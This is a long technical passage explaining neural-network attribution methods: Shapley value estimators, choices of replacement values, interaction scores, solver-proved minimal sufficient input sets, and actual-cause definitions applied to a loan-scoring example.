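Computing the scores exactly requires v for every subset of the features, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. Twenty features have about a million subsets and thirty have over a billion. The simplest remedy is to sample random orders and average the credits. The estimate is right on average, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. For the two-input network, 100 random orders give each score a standard error of 0.05.

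Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's own estimator, uses each evaluation for all the features at once. It fits a linear function to masked outputs as LIME does, but with the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ]

for a subset of size s, where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of that size. If the fit covers every subset, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. With ten features, a subset of one feature gets 70 times the weight of a subset of five.

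Many estimators also pair each sampled subset with its complement, meaning all the features it leaves out. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this works. They split v into two parts:

odd part = [v(S) − v(complement of S)] / 2, even part = [v(S) + v(complement of S)] / 2.

Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and pairing separates it from the even part. In the two-input network, the odd part is −0.5 with no inputs, 0 with either one and 0.5 with both. Adding each input raises it by 0.5, which is that input's Shapley value.

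OddSHAP fits only the odd part. With about 100 evaluations per feature, it had the best average rank of eleven estimators across eight problems. On a health survey with 79 features, its mean squared error was 0.000058, compared with 0.0035 for sampling random orders. But an estimator based on decision trees was slightly more accurate on a small text model and a vision model.

Other recent estimators choose each subset based on the results so far. *ShaplEIG* (2026) evaluates the subset expected to most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the scores, but choosing it can take longer than running the network. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) cuts the time spent choosing by a factor of up to 1,634. It beats non-adaptive estimators at equal total time when each evaluation takes at least about a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough.

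### What replaces a removed feature

Most networks can't run with an input missing, so a removed input has to be replaced with another value. The three main options are a fixed value, a value drawn from the data regardless of the other features, and a value drawn from cases that match the features still present. According to *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), occlusion and RISE use zeros, while SHAP averages over values from the data.

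A table of four people shows how much this matters:

| Person | Age | Grandparent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | No |
| B | 17 | No |
| C | 70 | No |
| D | 70 | Yes |

Suppose a model outputs 1 if the age is 70 and 0 if it is 17, and never reads the second column. We want to explain its output of 1 for person D.

| Replacement | v(neither) | v(age only) | v(grandparent only) | v(both) | Age score | Grandparent score |
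|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 17, No | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unconditional draw | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional draw | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The conditional version gives half the credit to a column that the model never reads, because knowing that D is a grandparent reveals D's age. The unconditional version gives that column no credit, but it runs the model on a 17-year-old grandparent, who appears nowhere in the table. This is harmless here because the model ignores the grandparent column, but a network that reads both columns could output almost anything for such a person, which would affect the scores. The fixed-value version has the same problem, and its scores also depend on the baseline.

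The literature often calls unconditional draws "marginal" or "interventional" and conditional ones "observational". Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional draws but compute them by assuming that the features are independent. Standard Kernel SHAP software therefore usually draws unconditionally, as Sarpong and Commey note.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between unconditional and conditional scores depends on whether the purpose is to explain the model or the data. Unconditional scores always give zero to a feature the model ignores, whereas conditional scores credit any feature that carries information about the output, even if the model ignores it.

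Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from four features, leaving out body mass index. Conditional scores still gave body mass index some importance and lowered the scores of the other features. This is misleading for someone debugging the model, but it could be useful to an auditor, because a model that never reads a protected attribute may still depend on it through correlated features. They acknowledge that a simple analysis of correlations can also find these features.

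The case for unconditional scores is strongest when someone will act on the explanation. Chen and colleagues trained a model on loan records and then set each applicant's features to their averages, one at a time, in order of score. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the features were ranked by unconditional scores than by conditional ones. This result is weak evidence for unconditional scores in general, because the model was a logistic regression. In a linear model, a feature's unconditional score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly the change that the test measures.

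To make the case for the data, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They fitted a sparse model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit across each group. This suits a researcher who wants to learn about biology and cares little which gene the model picked. Another solution is to train a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, so that unconditional scores spread the credit too.

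Each option has a practical drawback. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that conditional draws require a second model of how the features depend on each other, while unconditional draws produce inputs outside the data distribution. Errors in the second model can look like facts about the network. With off-distribution inputs, someone can fool LIME and SHAP by building a model that behaves differently on those inputs.

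*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) argues that impossible inputs may be acceptable when the goal is to reconstruct the model's decision boundary, and that regulators may want to know how a deployed model treats unusual cases. It also considers causal Shapley values, which let an intervention on one feature change the features that depend on it.

Unconditional draws are the better default for finding which inputs drove a network's output, because conditional scoring can give credit to an input that the network never used. If unconditional draws produce many unrealistic inputs, it helps to compute both conditional and unconditional scores. A large gap between them shows that the answer depends on correlations in the data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) builds this comparison into its method by splitting each score into a part due to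 the model and a part due to dependence between features.

### Interactions

One score per feature can hide how features combine. The product x1 · x2 at (1, 1) needs both inputs, whereas the two-input network needs only one, yet with a baseline of (0, 0) both functions have Shapley values of (0.5, 0.5). An interaction score tells them apart. For features i and j, added to a set T of other features, the interaction is

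v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

The product gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so its inputs reinforce each other. The two-input network gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so its inputs are redundant. With more features, the Shapley interaction index takes a weighted average of this quantity over all sets T. Similar formulas measure interactions among three or more features.

In ordinary language, a word's effect can depend on the other words around it. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns the predicted sentiment from positive to negative. Single-word methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", but don't show that the two words work as a pair.

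The difficulty is the number of groups. A text of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and earlier methods that score every group stop at around 20 features. SPEX relies on the observation that only a few groups have much effect. It writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each group T:

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T).

Here S is the set of features a mask keeps, and F(T) measures the importance of group T. Most of the coefficients F(T) are close to zero. SPEX chooses masks that add the coefficients together in batches, so that many batches contain only one large coefficient. Shifting the masks flips that coefficient's sign in a pattern that identifies its group. SPEX then decodes the pattern using an error-correcting code, like those used to recover messages from noisy signals. The number of masks grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so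 SPEX can handle about 1,000 features. It predicted the outputs for new random masks up to 20% better than single-feature methods.

SPEX still needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It also relies on the fact that when a group of features has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In tests on film reviews and image captions, more than 80% of the subgroups one feature smaller than a group with a top coefficient also had top coefficients. Boosted decision trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) learn this nested pattern well, so ProxySPEX fits them to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts the interactions from the trees.

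The interactions then describe the trees, which may differ from the network. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ProxySHAP, which computes the trees' interactions exactly and can add an estimated correction for the difference between the trees and the network. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX and an older regression method. Many of the models it explained were themselves boosted trees, which favours a tree-based method, but it also had lower error on vision and language networks.

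The correction can make the estimates worse. For groups of up to k features out of n, the bound on its variance grows as n^(k−1) divided by the number of evaluations. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly when there are fewer than 30 features or when the number of evaluations is far above n^(k−1).

### How many evaluations, and how to spot sampling error

The table gives rough figures for an input with 100 features.

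| Method | Evaluations | With 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One per feature, plus the original | 101 |
| LIME | Set by the user | 5,000 in one of the original timing tests |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^n | About 10^30 |
| Estimated Shapley values | About 100 per feature in the OddSHAP comparison | 10,000 |
| ProxySPEX | 2 to 8 times n log2 n | About 1,300 to 5,300 |
| SPEX | Grows with log n | About 20,000 |

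At a tenth of a second per run, 10,000 evaluations take about 17 minutes. Drawing replacements from the data requires more runs, because each v(S) is an average over many draws. With 100 draws per subset, 10,000 subsets require a million runs. The easiest way to reduce the number of runs is to score larger units. A 400-word article may have only 20 sentences, which is few enough for exact Shapley values if the network is fast.

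Sampling error is easy to overlook because the scores still add up to the right total. Integrated gradients with too few points can miss that total, but the credits from a single random order always match it, and Kernel SHAP forces its scores to match it. For the two-input network, one random order gives (1, 0) or (0, 1). Both add up to 1, and both seem to show clearly that one input produced the whole output.

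Repeating the analysis with new random masks reveals sampling error. If two features swap places between runs, that number of evaluations is too small to rank them reliably. LIME needs the same check, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that LIME's explanations contain several sources of uncertainty. ShapleyOG reports a margin of uncertainty for each score, and Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement*, estimates the variance of Kernel SHAP scores by resampling the evaluations already made (bootstrapping). These estimates cover only the error from the choice of subsets. More evaluations make the scores more precise but don't correct errors caused by poorly chosen replacement values.

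## Finding a smallest set of inputs that is enough

Attribution scores rank the features but don't show how many are enough to determine the prediction. If ten pixels of a dog photo have high scores, the prediction may still depend on the eleventh. A more definite answer is a set of features that fixes the prediction whatever values the others take. Sampling can't prove that a set does this, because an untested combination of values might change the label. Researchers have therefore turned to symbolic analysis, which engineers use to prove that programs behave correctly.

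### From a ranking to a condition

The main tool is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. Given a list of conditions on unknown numbers, such as x + y > 3 and x < 1, it either finds values that meet all of them, proves that none exist, or stops without an answer. A ReLU network is easy to write as a list of such conditions, because each unit computes a weighted sum and then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

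In *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues describe how to get an explanation from a solver. We write down the network's equations and the allowed range of each input, and add the condition that the network outputs a class other than the one it actually gave. If we also fix every input at its actual value, the conditions contradict each other. We then free the inputs one at a time. As long as the contradiction remains, the inputs still fixed are enough to determine the class.

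*Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepCheck, an early system that ranks pixels without a solver. DeepCheck translates the network into an ordinary program in which each ReLU becomes an if-statement. It then uses symbolic execution, which runs the program with symbols in place of input values and records the condition for each branch taken. For one image, the branches are known, and along them each output is a linear expression in the pixels. DeepCheck ranks the pixels using their coefficients in the expression for the predicted class.

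These coefficients are the plain gradient, so for the two-input network f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) at (1, 1), they are both 0. But symbolic execution also records the condition under which the expression holds, which here is x1 + x2 ≥ 1. The output is 1 everywhere in that region. If neither input can be negative, fixing either one at 1 meets the condition whatever the other is. The condition therefore shows that each input is sufficient on its own, even though both coefficients are zero.

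Gopinath and colleagues used the conditions mainly to find small changes that alter a label. In one image of a handwritten 3, turning one pixel black made the network output 8. DeepCheck had ranked that pixel 21st out of 784, while a scan from the top left corner needed 346 attempts to reach it. For nine of the ten digits, they could change the label of an image by altering two of its four top-ranked pixels. These results show that altering highly ranked pixels can change a prediction, but not that keeping those pixels fixed is enough to preserve it.

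### SMUG: a solver for the first layer

Finding the smallest sufficient set takes much more computation than ranking pixels, because the solver has to search over masks. In *Scaling Symbolic Methods Using Gradients for Neural Model Explanation*, Sahoo, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020) first tried this on a complete network with only 32 hidden units that reads handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset). The solver searched for the fewest pixels that preserve the label when all the others are black. It solved 41 of 100 images. In a run with a 60-minute limit, it solved 34, taking 36 minutes on average, and failed on all 19 images of the digits 0 and 3.

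Their method, SMUG, makes the problem smaller by giving the solver only part of the first layer. It has four steps:

1. Treat the first layer's activations as inputs to the rest of the network, and score them with integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros.
2. Pick the k neurons with the highest positive scores.
3. Use the solver to find the smallest mask that keeps each of these neurons above a fraction γ of its original activation.
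4. Score each remaining pixel by adding up the scores of the chosen neurons that draw on it.

The solver's task in step 3 is to

minimise Σ M_ij, subject to L1(M ⊙ X)_t > γ × L1(X)_t for every chosen neuron t.

Here M_ij is 1 if the mask keeps pixel (i, j) and 0 if it blacks the pixel out, M ⊙ X is the masked image, and L1 gives the first layer's activations. Each condition is linear in the mask, so the solver can handle thousands of them.

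For photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, Sahoo and colleagues set k to 3,000 and γ to 0, and used one mask variable for each 4-by-4 block of pixels. Across 3,304 photographs, the pixels that feed the chosen neurons covered an average of 43.3% of the image, and the solver reduced this to 17.7%. For some photos that the network correctly labelled "parallel bars", SMUG highlighted the gymnast instead of the bars, which suggests that the network was relying on a shortcut.

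SMUG never runs the masked image through the whole network, so its results don't depend on how deeper layers respond to off-distribution inputs. But for the same reason, the masked image isn't guaranteed to produce the same prediction. The solver constrains only the first layer, and γ = 0 just requires each chosen neuron to stay above zero. In one of the five example conditions that Sahoo and colleagues print, the neuron's original activation is about 1,019. A mask could meet that condition by keeping one block that contributes 8.40, which would leave the neuron at less than 1% of its original activation. Two of the five conditions hold even when the mask removes every pixel, because the neuron's constant term is positive.

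In the two-input network, SMUG finds a mask that doesn't preserve the output. The hidden unit's value at (1, 1) is 0, the same as its baseline value, so the unit gets a score of 0 and SMUG doesn't select it. With no conditions to meet, the smallest mask is empty. Applying that mask sets both inputs to 0, and the output falls from 1 to 0.

### A metric that a small box can game

Sahoo and colleagues compared maps using the log sparsity confidence (LSC) score. To compute it, they draw the tightest box around the highlighted pixels, crop the image to that box, enlarge the crop to full size and run the classifier on it. Then

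LSC = log(max(0.05, a)) − log(c),

where a is the fraction of the image inside the box and c is the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Lower scores are better. A box that covers 30% of the image and gives a confidence of 0.9 scores about −1.1. For a map with continuous scores, they try several cut-offs and use the best one.

| Map or box | Median LSC |
|---|---|
| Best box from a brute-force search | −2.27 |
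| SMUG | −1.26 |
| SMUG without the solver | −1.23 |
| Grad-CAM | −1.10 |
| Fixed box in the centre | −0.64 |
| Box drawn by people around the object | −0.34 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.29 |

SMUG has the best LSC of the explanation methods, but the solver contributes little to it, because the box around a sparser mask is often about the same size. The fixed central box has a better LSC than integrated gradients, even though it depends on neither the network nor the photograph. A good LSC is therefore weak evidence that a map is faithful.

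Sahoo and colleagues show that a region can score well on LSC even if it barely affected the original prediction. They put a picture of a cat next to a copy shrunk to a quarter of its size, and the classifier recognised a cat with confidence 0.84. Removing the small cat lowered this only to 0.83, while removing the large one lowered it to 0.15. SMUG and integrated gradients both highlighted the large cat. The brute-force search, which tries rectangles on a 10 by 10 grid and keeps the one with the best LSC, chose the small cat. The small cat scores well because enlarging the crop makes it easy to recognise.

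### Sets that come with a proof

A guarantee has to cover the whole network. Let x be the input and R the set of inputs we allow. A set S of features is sufficient if

for every x′ in R with x′_i = x_i for all i in S, label(x′) = label(x).

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. Testing single removals is enough, because freeing more features only adds more inputs that could change the label. Logicians call such a set an abductive explanation. When R contains only inputs close to x, some researchers call the set an optimal robust explanation.

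Kolárik and colleagues give an example with three inputs, each between 0 and 4:

h1 = ReLU(2x1 + x3), h2 = ReLU(−x1 + x2 − x3).

The network outputs class 1 when h1 − 4h2 is at least 0, and class 2 otherwise. At (1, 1, 3), h1 is 5 and h2 is 0, so the output is class 1. If we fix x1 = 1 and x3 = 3, h2 is ReLU(x2 − 4), which stays at 0 for every allowed x2. So {x1, x3} is sufficient. It is also minimal, because the network outputs class 2 at (1, 4, 0), which keeps only x1, and at (0, 4, 3), which keeps only x3.

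A solver can also return a more general condition. In this example, x1 + x3 ≥ 4 guarantees class 1, because x2 can't exceed 4, so h2 must be 0. This condition covers many more combinations of input values than fixing two values, and it shows that x1 and x3 can substitute for each other. Such formulas can be hard to read for networks with hundreds of inputs.

Suppose both inputs to the two-input network range from 0 to 1 and an output above 0.5 means "yes". Fixing x1 = 1 keeps the output at 1 for every x2, so {x1} is sufficient. Fixing nothing allows (0, 0), where the output is 0, so {x1} is minimal. By symmetry, {x2} is also a minimal sufficient set. A report that lists only {x1} is correct, but a reader could wrongly conclude that x2 played no part.

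Minimal sets can also differ in size. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for which {x2, x3} is minimal even though {x1} is also sufficient. Most tools look only for a minimal set, because finding one with the fewest possible features is harder.

### Removing features one at a time

The standard way to find a minimal set is the deletion algorithm. It starts with every feature fixed and frees one at a time. After each step, a verifier checks whether any allowed change to the free features can alter the label. The feature stays free if the verifier proves that none can, but the algorithm fixes it again if the verifier finds a counterexample. This takes one check per feature.

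Many verifiers bound the winning class's lead over the others. If the lead is positive throughout the allowed region, the label can't change. In the two-input network, fixing x1 = 1 keeps the value going into the ReLU between −1 and 0, so the output must be 1. When both inputs vary, that value can reach 1 and the output can fall to 0. The verifier then searches for a counterexample and finds (0, 0).

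Bounds are often too loose to show whether a set of inputs is enough. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but a method that bounds the two terms separately can show only that the result lies between −1 and 1. Verifiers tighten the bounds by splitting the problem into two cases, one where the input to a ReLU is positive and one where it is negative. The number of cases can double with every split, so practical verifiers stop after a set time.

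In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) illustrate the effect of these timeouts with a small network trained on breast cancer data. The network has nine input features, and each free feature may move by up to 0.6. They ran the deletion algorithm twice. The first run treated a timeout like a counterexample and fixed the feature again. The second put the feature in a separate "unknown" class and let it keep varying.

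| Feature | Timeout means fixed | Timeout means unknown |
|---|---|---|
| x1 to x5 | Proved safe to free | Proved safe to free |
| x6 | Counterexample | Counterexample |
| x7 | Timeout | Timeout |
| x8 | Proved safe to free | Counterexample |
| x9 | Timeout | Counterexample |
| Resulting set | x6, x7, x9 | x6, x8, x9, with x7 unknown |

Both sets are sufficient. The first may not be minimal, because a verifier with more time might have freed x7 or x9. The second is larger, but it separates the features with a known counterexample from the one that remains unresolved. Letting x7 vary also enlarges the region the verifier searches, which makes counterexamples easier to find.

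De Palma and colleagues regard features with counterexamples as more important than unknown ones. The example gives some reason for caution about this ranking. The first run proved that x8 can vary safely while x6, x7 and x9 stay fixed, so the counterexample for x8 in the second run depends on also changing x7.

The result depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the features. In the two-input network, trying x1 first frees x1 and returns {x2}, while trying x2 first returns {x1}. On larger networks, the order also affects the size of the set. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, tried three orders on a digit classifier. The sets averaged 231 pixels when the algorithm went through the image in order, 176 when it ordered the pixels by Shapley value, and 153 when it started with the pixels to which the network was least sensitive. Attribution scores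 are therefore still useful for choosing the order, and the proof that the set is enough remains valid even if a poor ranking makes the set larger.

### Making the proofs faster

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels needs 1,024 checks, and each one can be slow. VeriX+, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces the number of checks by freeing features in batches. If the verifier can't prove that a batch is safe, VeriX+ splits it in half and tries again.

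Testing every feature separately, in parallel, and freeing all those that pass would be faster still, but unsound. In the two-input network, the verifier can prove that freeing either x1 or x2 alone is safe, but freeing both allows the output to fall to 0. But if adding a feature to the current free set produces a counterexample, that feature must stay fixed no matter how many more we free, so a tool can lock in all such features at once.

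FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, frees many features together. For every rival class, it computes how much that class can safely gain on the winner, and the most that each feature could add to the gain if freed. It can free a group of features if the sum of these maximum gains stays within the safe limit for every rival class.

Suppose the budgets for two rival classes are 10 and 20. Feature A uses 2 and 8, feature B uses 7 and 4, and feature C uses 3 and 3. FAME starts with C because its largest share of either budget, 30%, is lower than A's or B's. It can then add A, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. Adding B would raise the first total to 12, over its budget of 10, so B stays fixed for now. FAME then recomputes the amounts with tighter bounds and tries again. If the user wants a minimal set for the network itself, VeriX+ completes the search with an exact verifier.

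Bassan and colleagues make each check faster by shrinking the network. Their abstraction-refinement method merges neurons that behave alike and replaces the output with a range wide enough to cover the error from merging. A set that is sufficient for the small network is therefore sufficient for the original. A set can fail the check on the small network and still be sufficient for the original, so when a check fails, the method tries the counterexample on the original network. If the original network's label doesn't change, the method splits some of the merged neurons and checks again. Given enough time, it returns the same set as the standard algorithm.

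FaVeX, a tool by De Palma and colleagues, starts by checking features in batches, as VeriX+ does, but switches to checking them one at a time once a check on a single feature fails. It also reuses work from earlier checks. For example, it keeps the input that came closest to changing the label and varies only the newly freed feature, which is a much smaller search. On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs, FaVeX took an average of 30 seconds per image, compared with 477 seconds for batches alone and 688 seconds for one feature at a time. All three methods returned sets of about 287 features.

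The table gives average results for handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels. The radius is the most that a free pixel can change.

| Method | Network | Radius | Pixels in the set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX+ | Small convolutional network | 0.05 | 160 | 57 seconds |
| FAME, then VeriX+ | The same network | 0.05 | 114 | 34 seconds |
| Standard deletion | 1,400 sigmoid units | 0.01 | 409 | Stopped at 100 seconds |
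| Abstraction-refinement | The same network | 0.01 | 204 | Stopped at 100 seconds |
| FaVeX | 20 ReLUs | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| FaVeX with unknowns | About 230,000 ReLUs | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

Only rows that share a network are directly comparable, because the studies used different radii and hardware. The FAME and FaVeX teams each ran their own comparisons with VeriX+ or its search strategy. Boumazouza and colleagues found smaller sets than VeriX+ on three of their four networks. On the fourth, a traffic-sign network, their sets were larger (333 features versus 313), but their method took 9 seconds instead of 56.

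The network in the last row is the largest in these studies, with about 17 million parameters. With a 60-second limit per check, the standard approach took about four hours per digit and found no counterexamples. Allowing unknowns cut the time to 74 minutes and produced counterexamples for an average of 207 pixels. These averages come from only three images, and the network's designers had trained it to be provably robust, which makes verification easier.

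FAME also scaled to a residual network, which has connections that skip layers, trained on small colour photographs. The exact method ran out of time or memory on it. FAME's complete procedure freed an average of 241 of the 1,024 pixels, so about three-quarters of the image stayed in the set.

### How much the guarantee covers

The proof holds only for the allowed range of changes. In the two-input network, suppose each input can fall by at most r from its value of 1. If r is below 0.75, the output stays above 0.5 even when both inputs fall together, so the minimal sufficient set is empty. An empty set means only that the prediction is robust within that range. The network can still depend on its inputs, as it does here, where setting both to 0 would change the label.

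Bassan and colleagues measured how the size of their sets for handwritten digits depends on how far the pixels outside the set may vary. A radius of 0.007 gave sets of 59 pixels on average, and a radius of 0.012 gave sets of 219. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, both radii are changes of about 1%, which a person would hardly notice. So the proof shows that the pixels outside the set can change slightly without changing the label, but not that one could black them out.

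A wider range makes the guarantee stronger, but the verifier has to cover more inputs, and many of them may be off-distribution. A single counterexample is enough to keep a feature in the set, however unlikely that input is in practice. Tools such as ReX look for small sufficient sets by running the network on masked inputs, which takes much less computation but doesn't prove that the set is sufficient for all the values in between.

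A faster search can easily miss counterexamples. Bassan and colleagues checked sets from two sampling-based methods, Anchors and SIS (sufficient input subsets). On handwritten digits, 25% of the Anchors sets and 22% of the SIS sets were sufficient within the chosen radius. On small colour photographs, the figures were 3% and 0%. Anchors took about half a second per digit, while finding a set and proving it sufficient took two minutes. The test is strict, because sampling methods are designed to find a set that nearly always works and a single counterexample counts as failure. Even so, a set found by sampling doesn't guarantee the network's output.

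Many of the proved sets are also too large to interpret. On the largest FaVeX network, they contain 457 of a digit's 784 pixels and 733 of a colour photograph's 1,024. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that a set covering much of the image gives little insight, and suggest focusing on the pixels with counterexamples. For one digit, these pixels showed a recognisable change into another digit, but the average colour photograph still has 467 of them.

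Scoring larger units would shorten the list, as it does for Shapley values. A person can easily read a set of four columns from a tabular model with 15. Text is harder because words don't vary continuously. On a small benchmark of medical sentences, Bassan and colleagues found sets of about seven features in under a second, but the features were coordinates of the sentence's embedding, so a short set doesn't identify particular words. None of these tools has been shown to work on a current large language model, and De Palma and colleagues limit their claims to feedforward ReLU networks.

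Input sets that are proved to be enough are therefore most useful for small networks where a mistake would be serious and someone can justify the range in which the other inputs may vary. For a large image classifier, a heatmap is still the practical choice, as long as users don't treat it as proof that the highlighted pixels are enough to determine the output.

### The logical case against Shapley values

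Minimal sufficient sets can also be used to criticise attribution scores. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. They argue that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

A model with two yes-or-no inputs is enough to show the problem:

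| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

We want to explain why the network outputs 1 at (1, 1). Fixing x1 = 1 guarantees that output, but fixing only x2 = 1 doesn't. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {x1}, so x2 is irrelevant.

To compute the Shapley values, suppose that all four inputs are equally likely and that v(S) is the average output when we know only the features in S. Then v is 1.5 with no features, 1 with x1, 0.5 with x2 and 1 with both. Adding x1 first lowers the average by 0.5, and adding it second raises the average by 0.5, so its Shapley value is 0. Adding x2 first lowers the average by 1, and adding it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is −0.5. The Shapley values therefore give all the credit to x2, which is irrelevant, and none to x1, which guarantees the output.

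One reply is that the example computes Shapley values from the wrong score. To explain why the output is 1, we can use a score that is 1 when the output equals 1 and 0 otherwise, instead of the output's numerical value. The Shapley values are then 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2, as the critics would want. This matters for classifiers, where treating class labels as numbers makes no sense.

That reply doesn't remove every conflict. Consider a model that outputs 1 if either input is 1, and take the input (1, 0). Again {x1} is the only minimal sufficient set, but x2 gets a Shapley value of −0.125. A defender of Shapley values can say that the negative score is right because, when x1 is unknown, learning that x2 is 0 makes an output of 1 less likely. The definition of relevance leaves this out because it depends only on which sets of inputs guarantee the output.

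Another reply keeps Shapley's formula but changes v. If v(S) is 1 when S is sufficient and 0 otherwise, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0 in both examples. Marques-Silva and colleagues have since worked on repairs of this kind. But computing v now requires a proof for each set of features, which brings back the computational burden of verification.

The critique is right that a feature's Shapley value, whether low or high, doesn't show if the prediction needs that feature or if it is safe to ignore. The scores are still a valid measure of how the average output changes as features become known. The examples prove only that scores can mislead in this way. Finding out how often they do so in a trained network is difficult, because it takes accurate Shapley values and a way to prove that a feature belongs to no minimal sufficient set.

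## Finding causes when the inputs depend on one another

Minimal sufficient sets and Shapley values can both depend on combinations of inputs that don't occur in reality. Suppose a bank's network scores applicants using their income, expenses and cashflow. Income affects expenses, and both affect cashflow. If we lower an applicant's expenses but leave cashflow unchanged, we may create an applicant who could not exist. The network's score for that applicant doesn't show how the real one would have scored if they had spent less, because spending less might also have changed their cashflow.

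### Structural causal models

A structural causal model describes how such changes spread. Its endogenous variables, X1 to Xn, are the ones it explains, such as expenses and cashflow. Its exogenous variables, U1 to Un, stand for background factors that it leaves unexplained. Each endogenous variable has one equation:

X_j := f_j(parents of X_j, U_j),

where the parents are the endogenous variables that affect X_j directly. Once we fix the background factors, which together form the context, the equations determine everything else.

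An intervention, written X_j ← x, replaces the equation for X_j with the constant x and keeps all the other equations. Variables downstream of X_j can therefore change, while the causes of X_j stay the same. If we set an applicant's expenses by hand, their cashflow may change but their income won't.

### What counts as an actual cause

We can use the equations to compute the result of any intervention, but they don't define which variables caused a particular outcome. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition, which Halpern modified in 2015. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) applies the modified definition to neural networks.

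Let M be the causal model, u the context and φ the outcome, for example "the network's score is at least 0.5". The notation (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ holds in that model and context. A set of variables X with actual values x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** Both the cause and the outcome actually occurred: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
- **AC2.** Changing X would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables W held at their actual values w: for some x′, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
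- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

The set W is called the contingency, and it can be empty. Holding its variables fixed stops a side effect of the change from hiding the effect we are testing for.

In the two-input network f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), each input is 0 or 1 and neither affects the other. At (1, 1), the output is 1. It stays 1 if either input alone changes, even with the other held at its actual value, but falls to 0 if both change. The pair {x1, x2} is therefore the only actual cause, while the minimal sufficient sets are {x1} and {x2}. To undo a prediction, we have to change at least one input in every sufficient set, which here means changing both inputs.

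The answer changes if one input depends on the other, even though the network is the same. Suppose x2 copies x1, so that x2 := x1. Setting x1 to 0 now sets x2 to 0 as well, and the output falls to 0. This makes {x1} an actual cause by itself. Setting x2 to 0 leaves both x1 and the output at 1, so x2 is not a cause.

### A loan decision, worked through

Strobel and colleagues illustrate the definition with a network that scores loan applicants' default risk from five yes-or-no features. In the equations below, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two parts is 1. A background factor of 1 therefore flips the value given by the rest of the equation.

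| Feature | Equation | Background factor | This applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, high income | X1 = U1 | U1 = 1 | 1 |
| X3, high expenses | X3 = X1 ⊕ U3 | U3 = 0 | 1 |
| X5, has a guarantor | X5 = U5 | U5 = 0 | 0 |
| X2, negative cashflow | X2 = (X3 ∧ ¬X1) ⊕ U2 | U2 = 1 | 1 |
| X4, unsecured exposure | X4 = (X2 ∧ ¬X5) ⊕ U4 | U4 = 1 | 0 |

The applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. The network's score is 0.66, which is above the bank's threshold of 0.5, so the bank classifies the applicant as high risk.

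First, we set high expenses to 0. Cashflow becomes (0 ∧ 0) ⊕ 1 = 1, so it stays negative, and unsecured exposure stays at 0. Only the expenses entry has changed, and the score falls to 0.41, so high expenses is an actual cause with an empty contingency.

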